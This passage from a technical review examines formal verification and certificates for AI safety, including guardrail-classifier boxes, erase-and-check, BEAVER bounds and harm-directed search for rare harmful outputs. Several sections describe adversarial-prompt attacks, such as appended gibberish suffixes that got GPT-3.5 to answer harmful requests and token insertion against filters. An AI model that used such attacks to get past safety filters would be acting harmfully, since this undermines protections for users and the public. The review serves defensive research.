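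Rice's theorem also does not prevent proofs about particular programs. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Max Tegmark describes a network that had learned to add numbers. An automated tool extracted its algorithm as Python code, and the researchers used Dafny, a language for writing verified programs, to prove that the code adds any numbers correctly, including ones outside the training set. They could prove this because addition already had an exact definition.

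The theorem does matter when a language model writes software and a verifier has to decide what that software will do. The verifier can stay sound by accepting only programs it can prove safe, though it will then reject some safe ones.

There are also undecidability results for transformers. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) examines whether an algorithm can decide, for any transformer that accepts or rejects texts, if there is a text it accepts. The answer depends on the input length and the arithmetic the transformer uses.

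| Input length | Transformer | Is the question decidable? |
|---|---|---|
| Unlimited | hardmax attention, expressive position information, exact numbers | no |
| Unlimited | the same, with precision growing as the logarithm of the length | no |
| At most n tokens | any computable transformer of polynomial running time | yes |
| Unlimited | numbers with a fixed number of bits | yes |

Hardmax is an idealised substitute for softmax that divides all the weight equally among the highest-scoring tokens. In the undecidable cases, the position information includes each token's position i and the sum of all positions up to i, both of which grow without limit. The proof translates an undecidable tiling problem into transformers of this kind.

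A deployed classifier has a maximum input length and uses numbers with a fixed number of bits. Either limit makes the question decidable, although the worst case remains very hard. With a length limit n, the problem is NP-complete if n is written as n strokes. If n is written in binary, the problem is complete for NEXPTIME, the class of problems whose solutions can be checked in exponential time. Both results assume that the transformers allowed include those in the first row. With fixed-width numbers but no length limit, the problem is also NEXPTIME-hard if the position information is arbitrary. Sälzer and colleagues add that incomplete methods remain possible even where they prove the problem undecidable.

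None of these results depends on what counts as harm. Even a solver with unlimited time would need a specification of which texts are harmful before it could search for a harmful text that a filter accepts.

### The dispute over safety specifications

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* proposes combining a world model that predicts the effects of an AI system's outputs, a safety specification that defines which effects are acceptable, and a verifier that proves the system meets the specification or bounds the probability that it does not. Dalrymple and colleagues grade specifications from level 0, which means no specification, to level 7, which would encode everything people might want in every context. A rule in ordinary language that an opaque AI system interprets is at level 2. Hand-written rules for limited properties are at level 3, and logical formulas that use neural networks to recognise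 human concepts are at level 4.

They take one idea for making specification easier from a co-author, Sanjit Seshia. In 2022, he and his colleagues advocated specifying the whole system when its parts are hard to define. Nobody can define correct object detection for a self-driving car, but engineers can define safe behaviour for the car as a whole, such as keeping a minimum distance from obstacles. The idea should also work for an AI agent that operates a computer, since a rule might forbid the agent to delete files outside one folder. It helps less with a chatbot, because most of a chatbot's effects depend on what readers do.

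Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people through nondeterminism. The world model allows a set of possible behaviours for each person, and the verifier has to prove safety for every behaviour in the set, so nobody has to predict what a person will do. But if the set includes everything a reader might do with an answer about chemistry, hardly any useful answer will pass. If the set is smaller, somebody has to justify what it leaves out.

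Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argued that strong guarantees against the most serious AI threats cannot be achieved in the near term. His main objection is that proofs apply to systems of symbols, while harm occurs in a physical world that nobody can model precisely. For example, a DNA sequence might do harm as the genome of a new virus or if inserted into a human cell. Predicting its effects exactly would require simulating a human body for years, but in 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes.

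Dickson considers misinformation from chatbots even harder to model. An answer might end up on social media, in a political speech or in an email to a stranger, so it is unclear whose minds the model should include. True statements and genuine photographs can also mislead when someone presents them out of context. And a person using a chatbot over the internet cannot check that a published proof applies to the system that is answering.

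A reader's reply to the essay objects that it attacks an exaggerated version of the proposal. Dalrymple and colleagues also list narrower goals, such as DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Checking an order against a list of known sequences does not require simulating human bodies. The objection is fair for this example, although Dickson also quotes a broader goal of bounding the risk of harmful applications for any sequence. The reply does not answer his point about chatbots, because a list of forbidden statements could not screen out misinformation the way a list of pathogens can screen DNA orders.

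Dalrymple and colleagues had anticipated the objection that the world is too complex to model. They reply that an AI system able to carry out complicated dangerous plans reliably would itself show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. But such a model might exist only inside a network that nobody can interpret, and they acknowledge that models of human behaviour may have to trade interpretability for accuracy. Their other reply is that every approach to safety makes assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit and lets the guarantee reflect their uncertainty. If the model is wrong with probability at most p at each step, a proof over n steps gives a real-world guarantee of

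(1 − p)^n

With p = 0.001, this is 90 per cent for 100 steps but only 37 per cent for 1,000.

Later work has mostly focused on the world model. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents learn a predictive model together with a symbolic abstraction of it that a verifier can analyse. It cites methods for measuring the abstraction's error, which partly answers the complaint that world models are rough approximations, but someone still has to supply the specification. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a review of 163 works, warns that even when a world model predicts accurately, errors in observation, memory, planning or feedback can lead to unsafe decisions.

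Hatfield-Dodds (2024) takes a middle position in *Formal Verification is Overrated*, supporting formal verification as one of several approaches but considering many papers' claims substantially exaggerated. This seems about right for harmful content, since exact rules exist for narrow cases but nobody has produced one for the general class.

### Properties written in human concepts

In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) tried to write properties in words. One is that if an image classifier predicts "truck", the concept "wheels" must be more strongly present than "ears". Such properties are meant to check that the classifier gives its answer for the right reasons.

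To measure concepts they used CLIP, a model trained on pictures with captions, which represents images and texts as vectors in the same space. The direction for "metallic" is the average vector of captions such as "a photo of a metallic object". The strength of a concept in an image is the cosine of the angle between the image's vector z and the concept's direction q:

(z · q) / (|z| |q|)

Mangal and colleagues tested a ResNet18 classifier, which represents each image as a vector w. They fitted a map z = Mw + d from these vectors to CLIP's. When they compare two concepts for the same image, |z| cancels from both sides, leaving a linear inequality in w. The classifier's last layer is also linear, so each query is a linear program, which took at most a few seconds to solve.

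The verifier is this fast because it checks only the last layer of the network, over a region of vectors. In the simplest version, the region is a box around the vectors of all the images that the classifier assigned to one class. Mangal and colleagues tested only concept comparisons that held for more than 95 per cent of the training images. But if even one of the images used to build the box violates the property, its vector is a counterexample and no proof is possible.

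The researchers state that their verification is sound only with respect to how CLIP and the map interpret the concepts. They checked this interpretation statistically on a dataset with ten classes and 18 annotated attributes, such as "wheels" and "hairy". For trucks, the expected comparisons held consistently, except those involving the concept "text". The map accounted for about 79 per cent of the variation in CLIP's vectors on test images.

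In one case, the classifier labelled a picture of a plane as a ship. CLIP labelled the picture correctly when given the image directly, but labelled it "ship" when given the classifier's vector through the map. A property about ships could hold for this vector even though the picture shows a plane.

A follow-up study by Hu, Gopinath and colleagues, *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)* (2025), suggests that such cases matter. They used CLIP to estimate whether an error arose in the last layer or in the encoder, the part of the network before it, and attributed about 40 per cent of ordinary misclassifications and 90 per cent of adversarial ones to the encoder. A proof about the last layer provides little information about these errors.

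Hu and colleagues used the concepts for monitoring instead of proof. For each new image, their program compares the relative strengths of all pairs of concepts with the patterns typical of correct and incorrect answers. It detected both kinds of error with about 80 per cent accuracy. The method gives no guarantee, but it works on the actual image and doesn't require a region of vectors.

One could write a similar property with "dangerous advice" in place of "wheels". A proof of it would depend on the captions chosen to describe danger, the model that encodes them, the map between the two models and the examples that define the region. Researchers could validate "wheels" because people agree on which vehicles have them. To validate "dangerous advice", they would first need labels that people accept, even for texts whose danger depends on the reader.

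## What has been certified about harmful prompts and outputs

Existing certificates replace a general definition of harm with something a program can evaluate, such as a set of known toxic texts, a trained filter or a list of forbidden strings. Some certificates apply to a filter that screens prompts, and others to a language model's answers.

### Boxes around toxic texts

A guardrail classifier screens the text that goes into or comes out of a language model. Kezins and colleagues describe their work, from May 2026, as the first formal safety analysis of such classifiers. In the classifiers they studied, a transformer turns the text into a vector x, and a classification head turns the vector into a score between 0 and 1:

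z = w·x + b
score = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

The classifier flags a text as harmful if its score exceeds a threshold. Kezins and colleagues define harm by example. They ran 10,000 toxic texts through the transformer and drew a box around the resulting vectors. The property to verify is that the classifier's head flags every vector in the box.

The score always rises with z, so the verifier only has to find the lowest z. As in interval bound propagation, it takes a coordinate's lower limit l where the weight is positive and its upper limit u where the weight is negative:

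z_min = Σ min(w_i l_i, w_i u_i) + b

The point with these coordinates is the worst corner of the box. Suppose that w = (2, −1), b = −0.5 and the threshold is 0.5. If x1 lies between 0.4 and 0.9 and x2 between 0.1 and 0.6, the worst corner is (0.4, 0.6):

z_min = 0.8 − 0.6 − 0.5 = −0.3

The score there is 0.43, so the answer is SAT. If x1 lies between 0.6 and 0.9 and x2 between 0.1 and 0.4, the worst corner is (0.6, 0.4), where z is 0.3 and the score is 0.57. The answer is then UNSAT, which means the head flags every vector in this smaller box.

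This calculation is exact for a single layer and takes one small step per coordinate, so it is fast even for a classifier based on a model with eight billion parameters. But the proof covers only the head, not the transformer, which is much harder to verify.

Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers, starting from BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, on a safety dataset called AEGIS 2.0. The toxic texts came from ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless machine-generated texts. They tried a single box around all the toxic texts and several smaller boxes around clusters of them. As with the paraphrase hyper-rectangles, they first rotated the axes to make the boxes tighter.

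They also used two thresholds. The optimal one gives the best balance between missed toxic texts and false alarms on a small evaluation set. The pessimistic one is the lowest score among the 100 toxic texts in that set. The table includes a second kind of certificate, based on Gaussian mixtures.

| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Optimal threshold | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Pessimistic threshold | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
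| Toxic evaluation texts flagged at the optimal threshold | 86 of 100 | 85 of 100 | 100 of 100 |
| Lowest score among the 10,000 toxic texts | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Single box, either threshold | SAT | SAT | SAT |
| Several boxes, either threshold | SAT | SAT | SAT |
| Gaussian certificate, optimal threshold | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Gaussian certificate, pessimistic threshold | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.80 |

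### Why the boxes failed

A single box around all 10,000 vectors includes those of any texts the classifier misses, so one miss is enough for SAT. The lowest scores in the table are all below both thresholds, so running the classifiers on the 10,000 texts would have given the same result without verification.

Kezins and colleagues report these misses and take them as confirmation that the SAT results are not just a side effect of drawing the boxes too large. The two missed texts they print are lists of derogatory statements about women and about Chinese people, so these at least look like real errors. The argument holds for the single boxes but is weaker for the clusters, because the clustering algorithm can exclude outliers from every cluster, and the missed texts may be among them. They also give only one verdict for each set of boxes, so it is unclear how many of the smaller boxes failed.

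A box can fail even if the classifier flags every text in it. Suppose the larger box in the example comes from two texts with vectors (0.4, 0.1) and (0.9, 0.6). Their z values are 0.2 and 0.7, so the classifier flags both. The box still fails at (0.4, 0.6), which may not be the vector of any text.

This problem grows quickly with the number of coordinates. Vectors in the small version of GPT-2 have 768 of them. If the coordinates were independent, normally distributed and equally important to the score, the lowest z among 10,000 texts would typically be just under 4 standard deviations below average. The worst corner of the box combines the extreme values of all the coordinates, so its z would be about 107 standard deviations below average. With a single box of this kind, a verifier would return SAT for almost any classifier.

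A tighter region, such as the convex hull of the 10,000 vectors, would not help much. The head is linear, so its lowest value over the hull occurs at one of those vectors, and verifying the hull is the same as testing the texts. A box covers more than the hull, so an UNSAT result would add information, but none of the boxes produced one.

The boxes also contain harmless texts. Kezins and colleagues built boxes from 9,900 toxic texts and checked whether another 100 toxic texts and 100 harmless texts fell inside them. They report a precision of 56 per cent for GPT-2, which means at least 44 of the harmless texts were inside the single box. The property requires the classifier to flag these harmless texts too, so a classifier that labelled every text correctly would fail it.

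For Llama, the single box contained only 23 of the 100 new toxic texts, and the best set of smaller boxes contained 28. Kezins and colleagues attribute this mainly to the way the larger model spreads out its representations of harm. The number of coordinates may explain much of it. A new vector falls outside the box if it sets a record, high or low, in any coordinate. If it comes from the same distribution as the other 9,900, the chance of this is 2 in 9,901 for each coordinate. With independent coordinates, the chance of staying inside would be

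(1 − 2/9,901)^768 ≈ 0.86

for GPT-2, where the measured share was 0.83. For Llama's 4,096 coordinates it would be only 0.44.

### Gaussian certificates

The Gaussian certificates replace the box with a probability distribution. Kezins and colleagues fitted a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell-shaped distributions, to the 10,000 vectors. Under each Gaussian in the mixture, z has a normal distribution, whose mean m and standard deviation s follow from w and b. The share of it above a threshold τ is

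1 − Φ((ln(τ/(1 − τ)) − m)/s)

where Φ is the same function as in randomised smoothing. In the example, suppose that the toxic vectors are centred on (0.7, 0.3) and each coordinate varies independently with a standard deviation of 0.2. Then m is 0.6, s is 0.45, and the head flags about 91 per cent of the distribution.

This figure describes the fitted distribution, which may not match the real texts. For BERT, that distribution is a single Gaussian, so the certificate depends only on the mean and variance of z over the 10,000 texts. Counting how many of those texts exceed the threshold would answer the same question more directly, without assuming anything about the shape of the distribution.

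The results on the evaluation texts suggest that this assumption matters. At the optimal threshold, BERT flagged 86 of the 100 texts, but its certificate is 55 per cent. Llama flagged all 100, but its certificate is 80 per cent. Differences this large are very unlikely to be chance if the texts all come from the same source, so either the distributions fit badly or the evaluation texts are unrepresentative. The Llama certificate had to be computed with a simpler Gaussian that ignores correlations between coordinates.

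BERT's certificate of 1.00 at the pessimistic threshold must be rounded, because one of the known toxic texts scores 0.070, below the threshold of 0.13. This lower threshold also produces many false positives. BERT flags 59 of the 100 harmless evaluation texts, and GPT-2 flags 83.

### Erase and check

In 2023, Zou and colleagues published a program that finds strings of apparent gibberish which, when added to the end of a harmful request, get a language model to answer it. Strings of 20 tokens worked up to 84 per cent of the time on GPT-3.5. Kumar, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Certifying LLM Safety against Adversarial Prompting*, gave a way to certify a filter against every such string up to a chosen length d. Their method, erase-and-check, has three steps:

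1. Run the filter on the whole prompt.
2. Erase the last token and run the filter again, and repeat until d tokens are gone.
3. Flag the prompt if the filter flagged any version of it.

Erase-and-check runs a safety filter on a prompt and on each version made by erasing up to d tokens from its end, and it flags the prompt if the filter flags any of them. If an attacker adds at most d tokens to the end of a request, one of these versions is the original request, so erase-and-check must flag the attacked prompt whenever the filter flags the original. For d = 20, 21 runs of the filter cover every possible added string of up to 20 tokens. The proof does not depend on how the filter works, so it needs no bounds on attention or any other part of the network.

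The certified accuracy is at least the filter's ordinary accuracy on unaltered harmful requests. Kumar and colleagues measured that accuracy on AdvBench, a collection of 520 harmful requests. Llama 2, which they only instructed to classify the text, detected 92 per cent of them. They also trained DistilBERT, a small transformer, on 400 of the requests, and it detected all of the other 120. When the DistilBERT filter was used without erasing, an attack that added 12 tokens reduced its detection rate to zero.

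The same argument works when the attacker can insert tokens elsewhere, but the filter must check more versions of the prompt. The table gives the number of runs for a 20-token prompt when up to six tokens may come from the attacker.

| Where the attacker may add tokens | What the method erases | Runs of the filter |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | the last tokens | 7 |
| In one block anywhere | every block of up to six tokens | 106 |
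| Anywhere, separately | every set of up to six tokens | 60,460 |

With DistilBERT, checking for one block of up to 30 tokens took 0.3 seconds per prompt. Checking for separate tokens took 0.3 seconds for two tokens and 28 seconds for six. Kumar and colleagues knew of no attack that scatters its tokens, and included this case to show that the method can handle it. They also tested checking only a random 30 per cent of the shortened versions. This detected over 90 per cent of attacked prompts in less than 0.03 seconds each, but it gives no guarantee.

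Erasing tokens can also make a harmless prompt look harmful. Erasing the end of "How do I kill a Python process?" can leave "How do I kill". Each additional version the filter checks adds a chance of a false alarm. Kumar and colleagues therefore included shortened versions of safe prompts in DistilBERT's training data. When the method erased up to 20 tokens from the end, it still labelled 98 per cent of safe prompts correctly with DistilBERT and 97 per cent with Llama 2. These prompts came from ChatGPT, so the rate for real users may be different.

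The certificate depends only on how the filter classifies the original request, so a filter that flags every text would have a certified accuracy of 100 per cent. DistilBERT's perfect score is better evidence because its false alarm rate is low, but with 120 detections out of 120, its miss rate on similar requests could still be as high as about 2.5 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The training and test requests also came from the same collection, so the score may be lower for other kinds of harm.

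The guarantee also holds only if the attacker leaves the request itself intact. If someone rewords it, translates it or replaces a single word, erasing tokens no longer recovers the original. This is a serious limitation because rewording is the obvious thing to try. Kumar and colleagues suggest extending the certificate to attacks that change the request.

### Bounding the probability of a bad answer

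A language model usually chooses each token at random according to the probabilities it has computed, so the same prompt can lead to many different answers. *BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025) computes lower and upper limits on the probability that the answer to a given prompt passes a test. The test can be any program that always gives the same verdict on the same finished answer. The paper first appeared in December 2025, and the figures here come from a later revision.

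BEAVER builds a tree of possible answers. Each branch adds a token, and the probability of a partial answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. At every step, the program takes the most probable item it has not yet dealt with. If the item is a finished answer, BEAVER runs the test on it. If it is unfinished, BEAVER runs the model once to obtain the probabilities of all possible next tokens. The limits are

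lower limit = total probability of the finished answers that passed
upper limit = 1 − total probability of the finished answers that failed

In a small example from the paper, a user asks for a command that lists files, and an answer fails if it contains any of three dangerous strings. BEAVER ignores items with a probability at or below a tolerance of 0.08. After running the model eight times, BEAVER has reached the following state.

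| Answer | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ls -la | 0.30 | passes |
| ls | 0.18 | passes |
| echo ~ | 0.10 | passes |
| rm -rf /home | 0.09 | fails |
| all others | 0.33 | not examined |

The probability of an acceptable answer is therefore between 0.58 and 0.91. If the test can reject an answer before it is finished, BEAVER can discard every answer that begins with a forbidden command, which lowers the upper limit to 0.83.

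The method resembles branch and bound but needs no relaxation of the network. Because the prompt is fixed, the program runs the model on specific inputs and gets exact probabilities, apart from rounding. It can therefore handle a model with 70 billion parameters, while verifiers that consider a whole region of inputs struggle with much smaller transformers. Wadhwa and colleagues prove that no program that explores the tree in this way can reach a given tolerance with fewer model runs.

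### Results for five models

Wadhwa and colleagues tested five models on three tasks, with 300 prompts for each. Every prompt combined an ordinary benchmark request with instructions meant to make the model misbehave. In the privacy task, an answer failed if it contained one of 3,294 email addresses from Enron's archive. In the coding task, it failed if it matched any of 64 patterns for insecure code. In the toxicity task, it failed if the Detoxify classifier gave a toxicity score of at least 0.5 to any portion starting at the beginning of the answer.

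A prompt counts as risky if the probability of passing is below 0.9, and safe if it is at least 0.9. A model may therefore fail on up to one in ten of its answers to a "safe" prompt. The table gives the numbers of risky, safe and undecided prompts.

| Model | Privacy | Insecure code | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 153 / 147 / 0 | 103 / 54 / 143 | 54 / 142 / 104 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 145 / 151 / 4 | 117 / 59 / 124 | 281 / 1 / 18 |
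| Qwen2.5-14B | 162 / 86 / 52 | 120 / 19 / 161 | 262 / 0 / 38 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 157 / 124 / 19 | 97 / 57 / 146 | 93 / 74 / 133 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 151 / 133 / 16 | 155 / 25 / 120 | 279 / 1 / 20 |

No model was best on every task. Qwen3-4B had the fewest risky prompts for toxicity, but more than Qwen3-30B-A3B for insecure code. In the privacy task, the model sees five addresses from the same domain and must supply a sixth, so it may sometimes guess the address from the pattern without having memorised it.

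Wadhwa and colleagues compared BEAVER with a program that samples answers and adds up the probabilities of the distinct ones. BEAVER found 7.6 times as many risky prompts on toxicity, 1.2 times as many on insecure code, and about the same number on privacy. The comparison favours BEAVER because the sampling program has to add up the probabilities of individual answers instead of counting failures.

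A standard statistical test would probably do much better than that program. The budget on toxicity was 2,500 runs of the model, enough for 78 answers of 32 tokens. If 13 of the 78 fail, one can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is above 10 per cent. Gemma's answers on toxicity failed with an average probability of at least 68 per cent, so a sample would expose most of its risky prompts. BEAVER's advantage is that its limits don't depend on luck in sampling, though they can vary slightly between runs because the computed probabilities do.

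The main obstacle is the length of the answers. BEAVER was tested on answers of at most 16 tokens for privacy and 32 for the other two tasks, while a chatbot's answer often has hundreds. If a model always had to choose between two equally likely tokens, every partial answer would have a probability of 1/1,024 after ten tokens. That is below the tolerance of 0.001 used for code and toxicity, so BEAVER would stop after 1,023 runs without finishing any answer longer than ten tokens. Even at 32 tokens, 46 per cent of the coding prompts remained undecided. A tolerance ten times smaller takes five to seven times as many runs.

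BEAVER also needs the model's exact token probabilities, so outsiders can use it on models with public weights but not on models they can reach only through a company's interface. Its bounds hold for the model's unmodified probabilities, so a different sampling setting needs a new calculation.

Some models write out their reasoning before they answer, which makes the full output far too long for BEAVER. Wadhwa and colleagues therefore sampled the reasoning and bounded only the answer that follows it. With Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking, the code in the reasoning passed the test in 164 cases, but the final answer was risky in 80 of these, so checking only the reasoning would have missed the problem. In the cases they inspected, the code in the reasoning stopped before the insecure line, and the answer then added it.

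### Answers too rare to sample

A model that refuses a harmful request nearly every time may still answer it once in a million attempts. Sampling is a slow way to find this out. If none of n sampled answers is harmful, the upper end of the standard 95 per cent confidence interval for the probability of harm, the Clopper–Pearson interval, is

1 − 0.025^(1/n)

If none of 100 sampled answers is harmful, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the probability of a harmful answer runs from zero to 3.6 per cent. Lowering the upper end to one in a million takes about 3.7 million answers, none of them harmful. The lower end stays at zero until a harmful answer appears.

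In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (July 2026) raise the lower bound on the probability of a harmful answer by searching for such answers. Their method explores the same kind of tree as BEAVER but starts with the branches that look most harmful. To find these branches, they use a model without safety restrictions to generate 64 harmful and 64 harmless answers to the prompt. They average the tested model's internal vectors for each group and use the difference between the averages as a direction for harm. The search prioritizes partial answers that are both probable and close to this direction.

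Whenever a partial answer fails the harm test, the program adds its probability to the lower limit and stops exploring that branch. This requires a test under which a harmful partial answer stays harmful whatever follows. If the direction guides the search poorly, the search finds fewer harmful answers, but the lower limit is still valid because every probability added to it belongs to a harmful answer.

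Nazeri and colleagues tried four requests for dangerous or criminal help on two models, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2 3B. With a budget of 1,000 tokens, plain sampling never found a harmful answer, while their search nearly always did. For one request to Llama, sampling put the probability of harm between 0 and 5.2 per cent, and the search showed it was at least 4 × 10^−7. In another experiment, the search found an unlikely opening token after which Phi-4 gave a harmful answer.

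The highest lower limit on the probability of a harmful answer in the four experiments was 1.3 × 10^−6, or about one in 750,000. Others were as low as 10^−34, which is too small to matter in practice. A language model gives every token some positive probability unless the sampling settings exclude it, so a probability of harm above zero is expected. The method can show that a prompt is risky, but it cannot show that a prompt is safe because it provides no upper limit.

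The harm tests were crude. In three of the four experiments, an answer counted as harmful if it contained any of three listed terms. One is the name of a common software library for analysing networks, and answers that mentioned it counted as harmful even when they also warned that hacking is illegal. This test would also flag a refusal that repeated a listed term and miss a harmful answer that used none of them.

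Wadhwa and colleagues wrote their own version of Nazeri and colleagues' method and compared it with BEAVER on 50 prompts per task. On toxicity, their version certified 6 prompts as risky for Qwen3-4B and 20 for Gemma-3-12B, while BEAVER certified 8 and 47. A prompt counted as risky if its failure rate was above 10 per cent, but Nazeri and colleagues designed their method for much rarer failures.

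### From one prompt to a collection

A certificate for a single prompt does not show how a model behaves on others. Wadhwa and colleagues extend their certificates by drawing 300 prompts at random for each task from a large collection and counting the risky ones. Llama-3.3-70B was risky on 155 of the 300 coding prompts, so with 95 per cent confidence it is risky on at least 46 per cent of the collection. On privacy, every model is risky on at least 42 per cent of the collection. Undecided prompts count as not risky, so the true shares may be higher.

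These percentages depend on how the researchers built the collections. They combined 32 to 50 benchmark requests per task with adversarial instructions, which they generated by inserting sentences at random into a few templates. A real attacker might use quite different instructions, and most users don't use adversarial instructions. The certificate is valid for the collection, but it is weak evidence about the share of risky prompts in actual use.

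The collections are also small enough to check completely. The privacy collection has 10,000 prompts, and BEAVER took about 0.4 seconds per prompt when running many in parallel. Verifying all of them would take little more than an hour per model and would remove the sampling error. The other two collections would take between five and six hours each. Sampling becomes necessary for collections too large to check completely, such as all the prompts a popular chatbot receives.

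Wadhwa and colleagues list other statistical certificates for language models, which cover bias, the risks of long conversations and how AI agents choose tools. These certificates rely on sampling or randomised smoothing instead of exact limits for each prompt.

Of the certificates in the table, erase-and-check covers by far the most prompts, but only because it relies on the filter's classification of the original request without verifying it.

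| Certificate | What it ranges over | Who or what defines harm | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boxes (Kezins and colleagues) | every vector in a box, for the classification head only | the labels of 10,000 texts in one toxicity dataset | harmful texts have vectors inside the box |
| Gaussian mixtures (Kezins and colleagues) | a random vector from a fitted distribution | the same labels | the distribution matches harmful texts |
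| Erase-and-check (Kumar and colleagues) | every way of adding up to d tokens to a request | the safety filter | the filter flags the original request, and the attacker leaves it intact |
| BEAVER, one prompt (Wadhwa and colleagues) | all answers to one prompt, up to a length limit | a list of addresses, code patterns or a toxicity classifier | the model runs with the sampling settings used in the calculation |
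| BEAVER, sampled prompts (Wadhwa and colleagues) | the share of risky prompts in a collection | the same tests | the collection resembles real use, and the sample is not an unlucky one |
| Lower limit on harm (Nazeri and colleagues) | all answers to one prompt, up to a length limit | mostly short lists of terms | an answer that has become harmful stays harmful |
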